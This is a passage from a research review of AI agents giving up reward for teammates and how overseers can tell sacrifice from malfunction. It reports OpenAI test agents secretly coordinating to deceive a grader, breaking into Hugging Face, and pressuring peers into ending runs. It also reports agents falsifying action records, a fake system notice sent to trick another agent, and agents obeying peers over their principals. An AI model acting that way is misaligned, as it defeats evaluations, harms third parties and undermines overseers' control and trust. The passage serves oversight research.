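In the full game, where both agents make their own decisions, Fable behaved very differently. It queried at 55.6% of opportunities when queries were free, 26.7% when they cost 0.10, and 5.6% when they cost 0.15. At 0.40 it never queried and always took its local reward. Its teams never succeeded at any query cost.

Sol changed in the opposite direction. At a query cost of 0.20, an agent with an equal share loses 0.05 by querying, even if it is certain that its partner will query, which is the same loss as in the nearest test below the threshold.

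| Model | Queried in the full game, cost of 0.20 | Queried with a scripted partner, loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 14.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.1% | 99.8% |

Fable was the most self-sacrificing of the three in the scripted test and Sol the least, but the full game reversed this. One possible reason is that the scripted test stated both payoffs, while an agent in the full game had to work out what its choice was worth. A cautious agent might also save its partner when the rescue is certain to succeed, but not when it depends on what the partner does. That could explain Fable's behaviour, though not Sol's. An overseer shouldn't assume that an agent willing to sacrifice its reward in one setting will do so in another.

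Low team success in the full game doesn't always indicate selfishness either, because the team scores zero whether an agent refuses to help or malfunctions. At the normal cost of 0.10, only 48.9% of Fable's agents produced every required line in the right format. For Mistral NeMo 12B, a smaller open model, the figure was 7.4%, so its failures mainly show that it couldn't follow the rules.

Opus always used the right format, so its response to larger teams is easier to interpret. As teams grew from two agents to ten, its query rate fell from 90.0% to 14.7%. Success requires every agent to query, so larger teams increase the risk that an agent gives up reward without the team succeeding. In a team of ten, an agent breaks even only if each of the other nine has about a 98.8% chance of querying. Sol still queried 96% of the time in teams of ten, but those teams succeeded only 68.9% of the time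 because a single missing warning made a team fail.

### Perfect results with almost no help

Malenfant also looked at whether training makes agents more helpful. In one method, GEPA, a model reviews scored records of its own attempts and rewrites its instructions. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did this three times from different starting points. Its average team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

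Muse had found that the most valuable option is always the unsafe one, a regularity Malenfant built into the game. Nobody tells the agents this, and a single game doesn't reveal it, but it shows up across many scored games. All three sets of instructions told the agents to avoid the most valuable option and take the next one. This made querying pointless, because a pair that can predict both hazards keeps its local rewards and can score 1.00, while a pair that queries can score at most 0.55.

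Malenfant then froze the instructions and changed the regularity.

| Muse's team success (query rate in brackets) | Most valuable option always unsafe | Hazard unrelated to value | Least valuable option always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 22.2% (51.1%) | 89.1% (86.7%) | 100.0% (85.2%) |
| After GEPA | 100.0% (0.3%) | 12.5% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, the optimised agents never made an unsafe choice, but they always passed over the best option and so always failed. The unoptimised results show that teams could still solve the changed games, but they don't reliably show how hard each version was, because Muse queried much more often in the changed games. An agent can't see the regularity when it decides whether to query, so the runs must have differed in some other way.

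Opus gives a cleaner comparison. GEPA produced three sets of instructions for it, and all three reached 100% success on the original game, so an overseer who measured only team success there would have rated them the same. With one set, the agents queried every time and stayed at 100% when the regularity changed. With the other two, they almost never queried, and their success fell to 12.5% and then 0%, as Muse's did.

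The agents that stopped querying hadn't become selfish. While the pattern held, a query would have carried a 0.10 penalty and given the team no new information, so its difference reward would have been negative. Their weakness was relying on a pattern that could change, and this wasn't visible in their local scores or the team's result.

### Training on cases that look the same

Malenfant designed another method, CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), to stop agents from learning such shortcuts. In each case, one of the two most valuable options is unsafe. CREDIT creates four versions of each pair of cases, covering every combination of unsafe options. The versions look identical to the agents, so no rule based on visible values can solve all four.

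For each version h, CREDIT replays the game with the agent's query and with a local answer instead, and compares the scores:

V(h) = R(query, h) − R(best local answer, h)

The agent's credit is the smallest V(h) across the four versions, or zero if that is negative or the agent failed to query in any version. Suppose the pair scores 0.55 when both agents query. If one agent answers its own question instead, its partner gets no warning, and the pair scores 0.20 if the partner chooses wrongly and 0.775 if it chooses correctly. The query is therefore worth 0.35 in the first case and −0.225 in the second. The agent gets no credit, although its query helps the team in some versions, and many useful sacrifices would fail this strict test.

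CREDIT trains the agents in four stages. They learn when to query, then how to report what they found, then how to use a warning, and finally how to do all three together. In each of the first three stages, the method performs the other two steps correctly, so that a badly written report doesn't make a useful query look worthless.

With instructions trained this way, Muse and Opus queried and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. For Opus, the credit in the final stage was zero for all three sets of instructions. They still passed because the stopping rule also counts correct formatting, queries and use of warnings. Opus's success must therefore have come more from the earlier stages, or from the fact that it already queried 90% of the time. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99.0% of the time in the original game, but its teams succeeded only 42.2% of the time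 because they often failed to pass on or use the warnings.

The trained agents also kept giving up reward when their help was worthless. In the version of the task where the least valuable option is always the unsafe one, an agent that picks the best visible option is always right. Opus still queried every time, and none of its queries improved the result. Querying was reasonable because Opus couldn't know which version it was in, but the people paying for the queries got a score of 0.55 where 1.00 was possible.

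### When helping costs time or computing power

In Malenfant's scripted game, the reward is a number in a prompt. The game shows how a model chooses between two stated payoffs, which may differ from what it does when helping uses up time it needs for its own work. Malenfant also decided in advance what the sacrifice would be, whereas OpenAI's agents in July 2026 found their own ways to put their scores at risk.

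A common test of whether agents favour their own group can't show whether they would sacrifice their own reward, because the agent splits ten points between two peers and gets nothing either way. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) adds an option to keep the points, so the agent loses each point it gives away and the test can reveal a sacrifice.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) varied how much an agent had to give up to help a peer in a shared code repository. One agent needed a change to a file that its peer owned, and the reviewer who normally handled such requests was unavailable. The agents had separate tasks and no shared reward. The researchers limited the owner's turns on each task and ran each condition 20 times with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

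| Owner's turns per task | Tasks in which the owner made the change |
|---|---|
| 15 | 86% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 4, with an instruction to help if possible | 87% |

With 15 turns, the owners also passed the tests for their own tasks every time, so most of those favours probably didn't interfere with their own work. The favours disappeared once they did. The last row shows that four turns were enough to help, so the owners that didn't help could have. This fits Sol's behaviour with a scripted partner much better than Fable's. The results also show that one sentence in the instructions can lead an owner to help even when helping competes with its own task. Such help is not always welcome, since all these favours bypassed review, and in the main experiments many of them broke something that an absent team relied on.

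Other models do give up resources they need. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) put an agent on a computing cluster with just enough capacity to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrived and could run nothing unless the first paused or cancelled some of its queued jobs. Grok 4.3 gave up places in the queue most often, followed by GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less. The highest and lowest rates differed by 17 percentage points.

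Cassel and colleagues also found that Opus 4.8 showed more concern for other agents when it lost less by helping. In Malenfant's scripted test, the same model was more willing to help when its loss was larger. The settings differ in many ways, including that Malenfant's involved a safety hazard and Cassel's involved a place in a queue. If Opus was responding to the hazard, the size of its own loss may have mattered little in Malenfant's test.

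In the cluster experiment, a Gemini agent also tried to trick a Kimi agent that had kept its places. It sent a message disguised as a system notice, which said that the simulation had ended and told the Kimi agent to cancel its jobs. Agents generally recognised that such messages came from the other agent. If one had obeyed, an overseer reading the log could have thought it was giving up its jobs to help a peer, when it had been deceived. Even when a transfer is genuine, Cassel and colleagues don't claim to know the motive. An agent may share its place because it cares about the other agent, or because it thinks sharing serves some larger goal.

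A small change in wording can matter more than any of these losses. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a simulated lake and voted on laws, including one that could remove a member. Agents volunteered for their own removal 91% of the time with one sentence added to the prompt, and 2.5% of the time with a different sentence. Appeals to communal duty made agents more willing to remove themselves but no more willing to remove a peer. Appeals to self-interest made them less willing to remove themselves and more willing to remove a peer. If this holds more widely, an overseer who wants to predict sacrifices should read the agents' prompts before looking for a fixed trait in the model.

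Agents may also withhold help when giving it requires no sacrifice. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that needed information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Teams of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated either the requests or the replies. With automated replies, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. It reached only 15% when software made the requests and o3 answered them.

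Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 94.6% of requests in ordinary runs but reached only 17% when software made the requests, and may have been overwhelmed by their number. All eight models date from 2025, so the rankings are probably out of date. Still, answering never reduced a model's own reward in these tests, so an overseer who sees an agent fail to help can't infer that helping would have reduced its reward. A small bonus for each truthful answer improved cooperation in the models that had been withholding.

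## Agents that gave up their own runs for an unauthorised project

In these experiments, researchers decided what an agent could give up and whom it could help. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found their own ways to risk their scores for one another, in a project that nobody with authority had approved. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

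### A message board among isolated agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the later attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's refusal to give up reward in Malenfant's scripted test is therefore weak evidence about how most of these agents would behave.

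Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on a service that all the agents could reach. Others replied, and the service became a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents' goal was to mislead the automated grader into passing them, and most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the grader worked.

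The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. The next morning it gave its notes to PHASEONE[big], a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. (METR writes "[big]" where OpenAI redacted part of a name.) PHASEONE[big] became an important coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that came from it directly or through others. The agents had built something like a team with an orchestrator, though no user had given PHASEONE[big] that role.

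Their goal also conflicted with OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted to measure what each agent could do alone, so any pass the group got by deceiving the grader would have made that measurement less accurate.

### Recruiting volunteers

METR uses the term "self-risking experiments" for tests in which an agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others. Some could destroy the software the agent needed for its task. Others gave a result only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so it could never use the result itself. An agent working alone would have had no reason to try these tests, and METR concludes that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have reached by itself.

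PHASEONE[big] often had a long-running agent look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. After many failures on July 10, the group recruited an agent called URI23816B, and several others helped it prepare. Its experiment partly worked, and one new detail about how the grader ran went on the board. Other volunteers crashed or disabled their own runs. On the evening of July 9, an agent warned the rest to stop one kind of experiment because all the volunteers for it had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours, though METR didn't confirm that the experiment was the cause.

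By July 13, the last day METR studied, the group still had no general way to deceive the grader. The volunteers may still have made sacrifices, because the definition of a sacrifice depends on the gain an agent expects.

In METR's cases, the agents that took the risk agreed to it first, though some did so under pressure. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported this behaviour under the heading "They sacrificed their own", which makes it sound as if the group chose its victims.

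### Four decisions

| Agent | Its position | What the others did | What it decided | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53927 | Small budget left | Urged it to try something that might end its run | Agreed | Its transcript ends just after the experiment |
| EARLY[big] | Very large budget left, but thought its task was probably lost | Told it to go ahead | Agreed after expressing doubt | Unknown |
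| KAM1196A | Some budget left, but thought its chances were damaged | Pressed it to keep a promise | Agreed after trying to delay | METR could not confirm that it went ahead |
| 49903 | About to submit an answer it thought was correct | Had already tried its idea themselves | Withdrew | It removed its experiment minutes before submitting |

Agent 53927 announced its experiment and promised to report back, but never did. Within about ten minutes, the others concluded from its silence that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. METR quotes none of 53927's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the agent acted for the group's benefit or simply did what a peer asked.

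EARLY[big] had much more budget to lose. It reasoned that ending its run would give the team information but might forfeit its own chance. After other agents told it to go ahead, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

KAM1196A first promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent asked it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the information "saves hundreds". KAM1196A weighed its "gut" reluctance to throw away its remaining budget against fairness and the value of the information to others, and decided to keep its word.

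Even if these stated reasons are accurate, KAM1196A's case is still unclear. It mentioned obedience, its commitment and the benefit to the group, but only the last could meet the third condition for a sacrifice. The record doesn't show whether the agent would have gone ahead without that benefit.

Agent 49903 had devised the kind of experiment whose result arrives after submission. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it before 49903 was ready to submit its own work. By then 49903 had a more ambitious version, but it was over 90% sure that its existing answer was correct. It thought the experiment could help in at most 5% of cases and put the risk of spoiling its run at perhaps more than 20%. With a 95% chance of passing, a 20% risk would have lowered its expected score by 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, while the experiment could have raised it by at most 0.05. In the reasoning METR quotes,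 49903 seems to consider only its own chances, although earlier volunteers had given the group information by running the experiment.

### How much the volunteers gave up

Many volunteers believed they had already failed, because they had seen the flag for their task by a route the rules didn't allow and thought the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They called this being "poisoned". One such agent received permission for an experiment only on the condition that it accept "permadeath". It went ahead, reasoning that it couldn't repair its own position and that the team wanted the test.

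An agent that expects to score zero whatever it does doesn't meet the first condition for a sacrifice. On this reading, the volunteers helped the project with runs they expected to score zero anyway.

The way the group chose volunteers fits this reading. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told KAM1196A that it would lose nothing. Agents also protected those that still had a chance of passing. They warned newcomers not to look at their flags, and advised one agent that hadn't seen its flag against trying a risky new method, because its clean record was worth more. But a group whose members were willing to make large sacrifices would also ask those with the least to lose first, if it wanted to limit its total losses. So the recruitment pattern can't show how much these agents would have given up if they had expected to pass. Of the four agents in the table, only 49903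 clearly expected to pass, and it withdrew.

For some volunteers, the expected loss was small but probably not zero. The group was looking for a way to undo the disqualification, and an agent with a large budget could have waited for one. To use invented numbers, if EARLY[big] saw a 5% chance that this would work in time, ending its run would have lowered its expected score by 0.05. If the experiment raised the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, the group would have expected three more passes. EARLY[big]'s sacrifice would then have been real, but small compared with the expected gain.

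Some early volunteers on July 9 are also harder to dismiss. One noted that if its own attempt succeeded, the experiment would be useful only to others, but it added the experiment anyway. According to METR, a malfunction in such an experiment could have interrupted the grading and made the agent fail. The agent doesn't mention that risk in its quoted reasoning, so it may not have expected to lose anything.

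The agents were also wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so agents that already had the correct flag could have passed by submitting it. If EARLY[big] had the correct flag and ended its run without submitting it, it gave up a certain pass while expecting to lose almost nothing. An overseer who compared the score it could have had with the score it got would put the sacrifice at 1 instead of 0.05. That difference comes from the agent's mistake about the grader, so it isn't evidence that the agent was more generous.

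### Helping peers and free-riding

METR had AI agents list the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
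| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

These are motives for joining the attack, not for volunteering to risk a run. Most of the 100 agents hoped to find something that would also help with their own tasks, so joining was no sacrifice for them. The figure of 21 may overstate altruism because it includes agents that expected favours in return. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

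METR saw no free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while encouraging others to do the research everyone needed. Agents preferred work that would help them, and a few stayed with their own tasks, but most shared their discoveries freely, unlike o3 in Yadav and colleagues' tests. Explicit trades were rare. Holmstrom's theory would predict more free-riding here, because a reliable way past the grader would have helped every agent on the board. But METR did not measure effort, and an agent that quietly did less than its share would have been hard to spot among more than a thousand transcripts.

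### What a single run would have shown

An overseer who saw only the scores would probably have noticed nothing unusual about the volunteers. An agent that ruined its run on a task no model had ever solved scored zero, as everyone expected, and one that read the board and left would probably have scored the same. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the hacking "clearly unethical" and declined to take part.

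The agents' reasoning, which the models write out as they work, revealed much more. OpenAI has monitors that read this reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An overseer reading EARLY[big]'s reasoning would also have learned that it was thinking of ending its run for a team it wasn't supposed to have.

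A single transcript is less useful for working out what an agent's loss achieved. Agent 53927's transcript stops after its experiment, but the warnings that made its loss useful to others were posted on the board later. The board also contained the requests and the pressure, but not the doubts that KAM1196A and EARLY[big] worked through in private. An overseer who read only the board might have thought both were willing volunteers.

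Comparing many runs also helps to separate volunteers from agents that stopped for other reasons. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. One of those transcripts could look much like 53927's if read alone, because both agents stop without finishing their tasks. The shared timing suggests that these agents didn't choose to stop.

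Some of the agents' records were also incomplete. Their virtual computers sometimes reset, which erased recent work from the transcript and the agent's memory but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages there that it had written but could not remember sending.

Investigators can be misled when they see only some of the transcripts, as METR was. During its first two visits to OpenAI, it had about 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the group's projects. It learned that this was an agent's name only on the third visit, when it had about 1,300 transcripts. It could then match messages to their authors, and traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them.

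### AI analysts and missing facts

METR's staff could not read all of this, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Staff checked what they could, but METR says it had to defer substantially to these agents and expects that some of their errors remain.

The analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project with a harmless-looking description, and the first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the others on the board had approved it. Like the agents, the second analyst treated the group's approval as a justification. Analysts with this tendency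 may also repeat an agent's claim to be acting for others without testing it, so METR's examples may overstate the agents' altruism.

Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but could not rule this out. In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had made the record of its actions differ from what it did, though all the cases METR found were small tests.

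It is also hard to say how common these sacrifices were or how much the agents gave up. METR describes "a number of" volunteers but gives no total, and it chose its examples partly because they were striking. OpenAI redacted the size of the agents' budgets, so outsiders can't calculate what EARLY[big] stood to lose. OpenAI had also locked away the internal research model after the incident, so METR couldn't run the most direct test of the third condition, which would have been to replay KAM1196A's decision with no benefit to the group.

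### Training as subagents

One explanation for why agents put the group's work before their own is subagent training, in which a model learns to work under an orchestrator. Such a model might come to treat any message that looks like an assignment as one it should carry out. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes this training played an important part in making its agents defer to other agents.

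OpenAI makes a narrower claim in its two written accounts. It says it trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. It lists agents adopting goals from one another as a separate problem, but does not say that subagent training caused it.

OpenAI has some evidence for the claim about communication. When it reviewed earlier training, it found rare cases of agents without the collaboration tool leaving messages for one another elsewhere, which training then rewarded. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Practice with the collaboration tool may not have caused this rise,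 because the same run also rewarded other things, including successful cheating.

The evidence on deference is weaker. Some agents deferred to their peers. One stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. But other agents refused to join the attack, and some vetoed their peers' proposals. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training to collaborate might explain why agents followed assignments from the board. Testing this was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

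Anderson gives two further reasons for caution. First, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission, though less seriously, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic probably trains its models as subagents too, but Anderson has no confirmation of this. If it doesn't, their behaviour must have some other source. Second, agents were unlikely to find OpenAI's message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been unusually easy to persuade.

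Most of the agents were seeking the same information about the grader, so shared interest could explain much of their cooperation without any learned habit of deference. It explains less about the volunteers, who could not use the results of their own experiments. Subagent training is a plausible explanation for their behaviour, but nobody has tested it. A direct test would train only one of two otherwise identical models to work as a subagent, then give both the same request to end their runs.

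## Telling sacrifice from malfunction

In the Hugging Face incident, investigators could sometimes read an agent's reasoning as it decided to risk its run. An overseer usually has less to go on and must first find out whether the agent chose its poor result. Agent A may have scored 0.3 because it gave 40 search calls to B, or because its search tool broke after ten calls. Nobody can observe the choice itself, so the overseer has to look for evidence that would differ between the two cases.

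| What the overseer checks | If A made a sacrifice | If A malfunctioned |
|---|---|---|
| Can A do the subtask alone with all 50 calls? | Yes | Usually not, unless the fault was temporary |
| Does A fall short more often when B needs more help? | Yes | Usually not |
| Does A still fall short when B needs no help? | Rarely | Usually |
| What happened to A's other 40 calls? | A passed them to a teammate it expected to use them | They went to waste, or the orchestrator reassigned them after the error |

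No single check is decisive. Even if A can do the subtask alone, its tool may have been broken at the time. Malfunctions can also become more common when B needs help, for example if B's heavy searching slows a server that A also uses. The order of events can be more useful, because if the first error message appears after A gave away its calls, that error can't be the reason A gave them away.

### A worked example with invented numbers

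An overseer can combine such clues with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / Σ P(H′) × P(E | H′)

H is an explanation, E is the evidence, and the sum covers every explanation H′.

Suppose that 90% of low scores in A's team come from malfunction, 9% from sacrifice and 1% from concealment. "Concealment" here means a shortfall that A chose for a reason other than helping its team and then hid, so a hidden sacrifice still counts as a sacrifice.

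The overseer sees in the log that 40 of A's calls went to B. The overseer then replays the run from just before the transfer, changing only what A reads about B so that B seems to have all the calls it needs. A scores 0.3 again.

| Explanation | At first | Chance that the calls go to B | After seeing the transfer | Chance that A falls short in the replay | After the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
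| Malfunction | 90% | 0.02 | 17% | 0.90 | 65% |
| Sacrifice | 9% | 0.95 | 79% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Concealment | 1% | 0.50 | 5% | 0.90 | 18% |

For sacrifice, the first step is 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.0855, which is 79% of the three explanations' total of 0.1085. (Rounding makes that column add up to 101%.) The transfer makes sacrifice the most likely explanation, but the replay then makes it the least likely, because an agent that gave up its calls for B's sake should have kept them when B had enough. If A had done well in the replay, the probability of sacrifice would have risen to 97%.

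The conclusion depends heavily on the starting shares. If sacrifice caused only 1% of low scores and malfunction caused 98%, seeing the transfer would raise the probability of sacrifice to 28%, but malfunction would still be more likely, at 57%. No one has good figures for these shares in real teams.

The calculation also assumes that the two observations are independent given the explanation. If A malfunctioned, for example, the chance of another shortfall in the replay must be the same whether or not calls went to B. That could easily be false. Suppose most malfunctions that send calls to B come from a bug triggered by B's request for help. Without the request, the chance of a shortfall in the replay might be 0.20 instead of 0.90. The same evidence would then give probabilities of 29% for malfunction, 35% for sacrifice and 36% for concealment, so the overseer would have learned very little.

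### Explanations that predict the same log

The replay in this example does nothing to separate malfunction from concealment. Each gives a 0.90 chance of another shortfall, so malfunction is 3.6 times as likely as concealment both before and after the replay. A hundred more replays of the same kind would leave that ratio unchanged. For any two explanations and any log x,

P(H₁ | x) / P(H₂ | x) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(x | H₁) / P(x | H₂)

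If both explanations give every possible log the same probability, the last fraction is always 1, and the overseer ends with the odds they started with. As in Heng's tests, more reasoning can't make up for a missing fact. The overseer needs a different kind of observation, such as whether A's search tool also fails when somebody else calls it, as a broken tool would.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make the stronger claim that a label based on reading a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. This is a reasonable standard of proof, but a transcript can still make one explanation more likely than another. For example, an error message just before A stopped searching is much more likely if the tool broke than if A gave its calls away.

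### Finding the agent and the step

Research on automated failure attribution measures how much models can learn from logs by having them identify the agent and step responsible for a failed run. The benchmark Who&When introduced the task in 2025 with 184 failed team runs, each labelled with a "decisive" error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) explains that an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones free to adjust. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

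The original Who&When results were poor, with step accuracies of 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). Results have since improved, partly because of better models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models directly for the answer. On the part with longer runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time, though the test was so small that one run accounts for about 3.6 percentage points.

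Better selection of what the model reads also helps. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the team's final result and traces it back through handoffs between agents and numbers, names or phrases that recur in their records. The model gets the connected steps in detail and a short overview of the rest. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this method named the right agent in 69.6% of Who&When runs and the right step in 46.2%. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash did slightly better on steps, at 46.7%. Both models had the correct answer to the team's task, which an overseer often lacks. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps, the models did not have that answer, and the method found the exact step at most 23.6% of the time.

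Guo and colleagues instead check how each agent used what it received. In their example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents only repeated the mistake. Step accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points when they added these checks to a map of the dependencies between steps. The checks can expose a malfunction such as a misreading, but they are less useful when A understood everything it read and then gave its calls away.

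Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than identifying the step where it began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, named the right agent in 59.8% of the longer Who&When runs but the right step in only 6.9%. An overseer who knows only that A was responsible can't tell whether the shortfall began with a transfer or a tool error.

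Some of these errors come from the models rather than from missing information. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations that small models produced as they read the logs. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. Better methods could therefore get more information from the same logs, but they couldn't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same log.

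### Errors inserted by researchers

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators made each one by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned a success into a failure, so they knew the cause of each failure in advance.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, tested a method on both inserted and natural failures. The method represents each step by its words and short character sequences, and learns to rank the faulty step above the others in the same run.

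| Benchmark | Type of failure | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (text runs) | Inserted | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| Who&When | Natural | Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.7% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| LongRCA | Natural | Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 23.6% |

Run length and dataset size explain part of the gap between Duan and colleagues' two results. The runs in TraceElephant average 27 steps, compared with about six in Who&When Pro, and TraceElephant has only 218 runs for training and testing. But inserted errors also leave traces that natural ones may not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a classifier that read the reasoning in each step without seeing the rest of the run. It found the inserted error in 100% of runs from one agent system and 95% from another. Because the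 classifier never compared steps, it can't have relied on contradictions between them.

In the first of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped right after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs learned to rely on this pattern. Their accuracy was at least 99.7%, but it fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

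On a third benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that saw only the words of the current turn tied with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. A method's score on natural failures is therefore a better guide to how well it would find a real malfunction. The 90.9% may mostly measure how well the method recognises inserted text.

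### A helpful shortfall has no label

None of these benchmarks has a label for an agent that deliberately did worse on its own subtask to help its team. Who&When Pro excludes such cases because it keeps only changes that made the team fail. That filter also removes many harmless errors. *VERSE* (2026) inserted 3,868 single faults into successful runs, and only 35.7% of them made the run fail.

The benchmarks of natural failures could contain sacrifices by chance, but the sample would be skewed. If A transfers its calls in 100 tasks, and the team succeeds in 75 and fails in 25, a collection of failed runs would include only those 25. A model that learned from it would see A's transfer only when the team failed. Luo and colleagues' method also instructs the model to judge each action by the agent's own task and what the agent knew at the time. A's task was to answer its question, so unless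 its brief allowed transfers, a model following that instruction could reasonably label the transfer an error.

Adding "sacrifice" to the list of possible answers would create a different risk, because a weak model might then label many failures caused by broken tools as sacrifice. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that decides whether an agent or a badly designed task was to blame for a failed programming test. The best version could run code and tests itself, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Weaker models blamed the task too often and made up plausible defences of the agent. METR's AI analysts similarly tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied.

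A suitable benchmark could reverse the filter in Who&When Pro, keeping runs where one agent's score fell and the team's result improved. It would also need matching runs where a tool broke at the same point and the team happened to benefit. Otherwise a model could score well by labeling every low score in a successful team a sacrifice.

### Changing what the agent knew

Replay can provide evidence missing from a log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose replays that change only the history the agent reads. Their four types of change suggest four tests for agent A.

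| Change to what A reads | What it would show if A now keeps its calls and does well |
|---|---|
| B reports that it has enough calls | A was responding to B's need |
| The same request comes from B instead of the orchestrator | A was following an order |
| A neutral message of the same length replaces the request | The request mattered, and not just the interruption |
| A working search result replaces the tool's error message | The error led A to give up |

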